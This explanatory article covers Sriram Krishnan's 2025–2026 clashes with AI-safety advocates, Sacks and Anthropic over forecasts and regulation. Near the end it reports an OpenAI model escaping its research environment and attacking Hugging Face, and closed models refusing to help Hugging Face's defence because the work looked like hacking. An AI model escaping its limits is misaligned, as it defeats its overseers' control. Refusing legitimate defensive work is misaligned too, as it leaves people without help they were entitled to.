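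Fortune (2025) described Weiss-Blatt as a tech-culture scholar who had spent years mapping the think tanks and nonprofits that warn of AI doom, and Sacks drew on her research that November. Mowshowitz said she had often argued in bad faith and that he did not think anyone could usefully engage with her. Nobody has to debate every critic, but a like-minded group can filter its evidence by choosing which critics to answer.

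Krishnan's view that AI safety advocates were insular had support from people who shared none of his politics on AI. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, a press report from the week of the dispute, summarised his post as calling them out of touch and quoted his advice to talk to people using AI in "their homes and organizations". Mowshowitz accepted that some researchers should talk to users much more, though many were software engineers who used AI themselves. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* was sympathetic to the movement but harsher, arguing that AI safety work had traditionally "excluded the public by design", with researchers, executives and policymakers talking behind closed doors and in long, dense blog posts.

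### PageRank in 1997

Krishnan then imagined people raising alarms about earlier technologies. In one example, somebody in 1997 studies PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, for "bio risk uplift", the extra help it might give someone making a biological weapon, and decides that search engines threaten mankind. In the other, a 1980s movement for "microprocessor computational safety" takes Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a chart leading to doom. He wrote that such people could have stopped a great deal of progress and handed it to America's adversaries, and he asked how to avoid the same mistake with AI.

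Mowshowitz agreed that stopping search engines or microprocessors would have been a terrible idea, but replied that almost nobody had proposed it. Many people do raise the alarm about AI, and some, including Mowshowitz in the 2000s, were worried long before the present systems existed. This is a fair point against the idea that experts panic over every new technology, but it doesn't prove the present alarm correct, since many people can be wrong together.

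The analogy has other weaknesses. Krishnan chose two technologies now known to have turned out well, but someone arguing the opposite could choose leaded petrol or asbestos. He also conflated studying a risk with banning a product. A competent study of PageRank would presumably have found little danger and no reason to restrict Google.

His microprocessor example does contain a useful warning, however. The imagined forecaster would have been right about the growth of computing power but wrong about the doom. Similarly, correctly predicting fast progress in AI does not show that it will end in catastrophe.

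### The normal technology view

Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the real disagreement was between people who see AI as a normal technology and people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He and Mowshowitz placed Krishnan in the normal-technology camp with Narayanan and Kapoor, who set out that view in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They argue that AI will change society gradually, over decades, and will remain a tool that people can control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They distinguish between new AI methods, the products built on them, and the slow process by which people and firms change how they work. Electricity did little to raise factories' productivity until their owners rebuilt them around the production line,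 nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but because most used it infrequently, it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust benchmarks as a guide to such changes. Passing the bar exam shows that a model can recall and apply legal knowledge, which is the easiest part of a lawyer's job to test. Where mistakes have serious consequences, as with self-driving cars, developers have to improve reliability in slow stages, and regulators often enforce the delay.

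This explains why Krishnan's questions seemed obvious to him and beside the point to some of his critics. Shopkeepers and office workers who use AI now are among the best sources of evidence about future AI if it will resemble today's, but they can tell a researcher much less if the main danger comes from systems that do not exist yet. So each side can look at whom the other consults and conclude that the other is filtering the evidence.

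The two views differ less on policy than their labels suggest. Mowshowitz accepted that if people could be confident AI would stay normal for ten years, it would make sense to concentrate on adoption and competition with other powers, while also investing more in safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought governments could prepare for a more drastic future with little harm if AI turned out to be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic measures premised on superintelligence, and think such measures would make matters worse if AI proves normal. But they also say that society "can and must" regulate new high-stakes uses of AI as they arise, so their view gives Krishnan better support against a halt to AI development than against regulation in general.

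### Whether imminent AGI was "proven wrong"

Krishnan had taken a stronger position before the October dispute. In a post on X, he called the notion of imminent AGI (artificial general intelligence, at about the human level) a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong". He posted this no later than 9 September 2025, when Mowshowitz (2025) quoted and attacked it in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*.

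The only reason Mowshowitz had seen Krishnan give for his position was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August. The model was a modest advance on the company's other recent models, and its launch went badly. Mowshowitz answered that GPT-5 was a very large improvement on the original GPT-4 and in line with the existing trend, and that it seemed disappointing because OpenAI had released several models in between. He accepted that Krishnan's position was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year, but not over the longer periods that matter for policy.

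Krishnan was more cautious in his October post, writing that there were "multiple timelines possible with huge error bars". That is hard to reconcile with his claim a month earlier that events had all but disproved one of those timelines.

He was right on the narrowest reading, because no system in the following year could do everything a person can. But the remark now looks like a poor judgement of where AI was heading. Todd's comparison includes FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would solve 32 per cent of them by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. AI had solved 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

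Progress on longer tasks was also faster than most forecasters expected. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon" by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. Most forecasters expected models to reach a time horizon of three hours, with an 80 per cent success rate, by the end of 2026, and they did so in April. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carried a $1 million prize, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

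The forecasters Krishnan had most reason to doubt overestimated the pace of AI progress, but not by much. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. At the lower rate, they said, the same takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or somewhat later if growth in computing power and staff slowed.

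These results fit the normal technology view better than they fit Krishnan's remark, because Narayanan and Kapoor expected slow social change even if AI methods improved very quickly. Todd found no large effect on economic output or employment by October 2026, as he and most other forecasters had predicted. But spending on AI grew faster than expected. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed that by July.

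## How the exchange ended and what Krishnan said later

The October dispute ended without a settlement. Neither Krishnan nor Sacks withdrew anything he had said, and no public reply from Krishnan to Clark or to Amodei's statement is known. The White House did not immediately respond to Nolan's request for comment. The few concessions came from Krishnan's critics. Ó hÉigeartaigh, for example, conceded that the range of people who make AI forecasts is narrow.

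In one of the last public moves in the dispute, Hoffman defended Anthropic and wrote that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were also trying to deploy AI safely. He did not include Musk's xAI in that list. He wrote that some other developers clearly disregarded safety and released bots that "sometimes go full-fascist". Sacks responded by attacking Hoffman's political funding and did not address his point about safety. Hoffman replied that Sacks evidently had not read the post, and offered to talk once Sacks was ready for "a professional conversation".

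Sacks was responding to a Bloomberg report when he denied targeting Anthropic. The report had suggested that his criticism was fuelling federal scrutiny of the company. "Nothing could be further from the truth," he wrote, adding that Anthropic had deliberately portrayed itself as a foe of the administration. The government's recent approval of Claude is fair evidence that the White House was not yet punishing the company. Still, Sacks had repeatedly attacked it by name, and the remarks about a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that Roytburg reported came in November.

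### The superintelligence statement

Krishnan quarrelled with the AI safety movement again later in October, over a statement from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably.

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, called the statement counterproductive. He argued that any policy implementing it would look much less attractive than the statement itself, because enforcement would require a global body with enormous power. He also doubted that existing research could continue under a ban that lasted until somebody proved superintelligence safe. According to Mowshowitz in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Krishnan endorsed Ball's view and called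 the text a "Stop AI" letter.

Mowshowitz, who had signed, objected that Krishnan was equating a ban on superintelligence with a ban on all AI, even though Krishnan had said that AGI was not coming soon. If Krishnan was right, the ban would hardly affect developers for years. Ball's worry partly answers this objection, because officials might have to police a good deal of ordinary research to be sure that none of it led to superintelligence.

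The signatories came from both the right and the left, which weakens Krishnan's claim that the safety lobby was allied with the left. They included Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, as well as Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

At the end of October, Mowshowitz wrote that one good thing about the argument was that Krishnan had asked some of the right questions, which gave people worried about superintelligence a chance to answer them.

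### The executive order against state AI laws

Krishnan complained in October that safety groups were using California to make law for the whole country. The administration responded on 11 December 2025, when Trump signed an executive order to limit state regulation of AI. Krishnan was "instrumental" in crafting the order, according to The American Conservative's *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration*, and a photograph in The Jerusalem Post's *White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave post* shows him at the signing.

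Krishnan explained the order at length on 28 July 2026, about four weeks after leaving office, on the legal podcast *Law, disrupted*. The host, John Quinn, a lawyer whose firm represents Andreessen Horowitz, agreed with much of what he said. Krishnan said that without a national law, big states such as New York and California "can really lay down the law for how the country acts", and that startups would have to hire lawyers to work out how to launch a model in 50 states.

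An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Krishnan described this one as a set of tools for trying to stop "onerous" state laws until Congress passed a national law, which he hoped it would do but did not promise. He said the order would protect what the administration called the four Cs: creators whose work or likeness others imitate, communities near data centres, children who use chatbots, and freedom from censorship and bias in models.

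This was a more careful version of his October complaint. He and Quinn discussed California's reach as the usual effect of a large market, which doesn't require anyone to sneak anything in. European privacy rules have put cookie banners on websites everywhere in much the same way.

Krishnan's main example was weaker. He said SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would in effect have outlawed open-source models because chief executives would have faced personal criminal liability. But legislators had removed the bill's criminal penalty, which was for false statements about safety, before it reached Newsom. The civil penalties remained, and developers could reasonably have feared those. Krishnan did not use SB 53, the law actually in force in California, as an example.

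### The administration's turn and Krishnan's departure

Anthropic's relations with the government became much worse in 2026, though officials other than Krishnan led the conflicts. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with the company. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says 'we are patriotic Americans'* (Ma, 2026) reported that talks had failed because Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

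In the spring, Anthropic's new model Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and the administration began to take an interest in testing such models before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described the administration's earlier "sneering dismissal" of safety concerns as having turned into something like mild panic. In May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that a possible executive order would set out how developers could prove models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug", as Fortune (2026) reported. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve new medicines before companies can sell them.

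The order Trump signed on 2 June was milder. It told agencies to ask leading developers to submit their most capable models voluntarily for cybersecurity tests, according to Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). Four days later Krishnan announced, without giving a reason, that he would leave at the end of the month.

Before Krishnan left, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and the company took down Mythos and its consumer version, Fable. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described the result as effectively a licensing regime that could eventually reach other developers. By then Sacks had moved to a presidential advisory council, and Axios named Ryan Baasch, a National Economic Council official, as the person continuing his and Krishnan's work, including their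 push for federal preemption of state AI laws.

Krishnan left on 30 June. In an interview with the Financial Times on 3 July, he ruled out the approach Hassett had suggested. "There will not be an FDA for AI," he said, as quoted in PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*. He said that making companies hire lawyers before releasing a model would slow progress, and that such an agency was "never, never going to happen under President Trump".

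On the podcast he compared such an agency with nuclear regulation, saying that regulators had approved no reactors for more than thirty years before Trump's return. There had been a long gap, but it ended in 2012, when regulators licensed two reactors in Georgia. Clark had cited the same industry in October to argue for modest early rules, while Krishnan feared that a regulator, once established, would delay everything.

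Krishnan's prediction was about a permanent agency, so the June events do not contradict it, but they show that the government can stop a model without one. When Quinn asked whether officials might block a release, Krishnan called the matter "theoretical and moot" because the companies and the government worked together so well. That was a strange answer only weeks after Commerce had forced two models off the market. A formal process with published standards could give a company more protection than a sudden letter from a cabinet secretary.

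Krishnan described Anthropic in friendly terms. He said the company had told the administration about Mythos before announcing its plans for the model, and he praised its later cooperation on security. On the June conflict, he cited Sacks's explanation that the government had felt "caught by surprise" and wanted time to protect critical systems such as power plants and banks.

### How Krishnan's view of AI risk had changed

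In September 2025 Krishnan said that events had effectively disproved the notion of imminent AGI. In July 2026 he told Quinn that "we are riding this exponent", that models would keep improving faster, and that countries were only starting to wake up to the consequences. He said the next 18 months to two years would be critical. This was a much more urgent view of the technology than the one he had held in office ten months earlier, though he did not say that he had changed his mind, and it is compatible with thinking that human-level AI is far off.

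His view of testing had also changed. In October he had mocked the idea of studying PageRank for biological risks. He now thought it reasonable for the government to see the most capable models a few days before "the people who wish us harm do". This would apply to only a handful of models, chiefly those with advanced hacking abilities.

He went further in praising a plan by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body to set standards for advanced models. Krishnan understood it as industry self-regulation, like the film ratings that Hollywood studios set up to keep the government from judging their films. Because the companies had the necessary staff and computing power, they would jointly handle models with advanced cyber or biological capabilities. He called it "a wonderful proposal", though he opposed giving foreign officials control of American AI.

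The plan is open to the charge of regulatory capture that Sacks had made against Anthropic. A standards body run by the largest developers could set tests that smaller rivals struggle to pass, without having to lobby a legislature. Krishnan trusts the companies because they know the most about the technology, but that expertise is also one of the usual explanations for such capture.

That July, one of OpenAI's models broke out of its research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. Krishnan acknowledged that this was perhaps one of the first escapes of the kind that "people have long talked about", but he was most interested in how Hugging Face defended itself. The leading closed models had refused to help because the work looked like hacking, so Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open model. Krishnan concluded that America needed better open models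 and that closed ones refused too much. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and tightened its monitoring. Both responses are sensible, but only OpenAI's addresses why the model escaped.

### Sacks and Anthropic in August 2026

Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture that August on the podcast he co-hosts. On X he added that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. He said models would wait in long queues for approval and that China would not accept the same constraints.

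By then Anthropic was asking for much more than it had in October, when its main achievement had been SB 53, a disclosure law. It had since backed similar laws in New York and Illinois, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* its chief executive, Amodei, wrote that transparency was no longer enough. He had favoured transparency while the risks were still uncertain, because detailed rules might have missed the real dangers, but Mythos had convinced him that the risks had arrived.

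Amodei now wanted the United States to regulate AI rather as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. His main proposals were:

- Qualified third parties would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power.
- The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse.
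- The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks in those areas, with safeguards against political favouritism.

Sacks's charge is stronger against Anthropic's 2026 position than it was in October 2025, because compulsory testing takes time and money, and a large company can spread the expense over more customers. Ball's warning about fixed technical thresholds applies here too. But the proposal would give officials a lasting power to stop Anthropic's own products, and the government was already treating Anthropic harshly when the company proposed it.

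Amodei replied on X that whether regulation helps large firms "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said Anthropic tried to design rules that slowed the leading developers and gave smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it favoured exempted companies with low revenue or small training budgets. Kahn thought Sacks was offering a false choice, and pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, though he accepted that big chains probably find the rules easier to follow. The comparison is loose, because a restaurant costs far less to start than a company training frontier models, and extra costs matter most to firms that can barely afford to compete.

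The argument about who had turned the public against AI also continued. The investor Gavin Baker, on the same podcast as Sacks, blamed Amodei's warnings. Amodei called the problem "a crisis of trust" and said the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the promised benefits. According to the Financial Times, as summarised by PYMNTS, some people in Washington blamed the administration's own enthusiasm for deregulation. Local opposition had halted at least 75 data centre projects in the first three months of the year.

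When Krishnan resigned, he planned to start an outside institution for AI policy, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026). By October 2026 he had also returned to investing and was raising a venture fund of about $500 million to invest in established AI companies, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund*.
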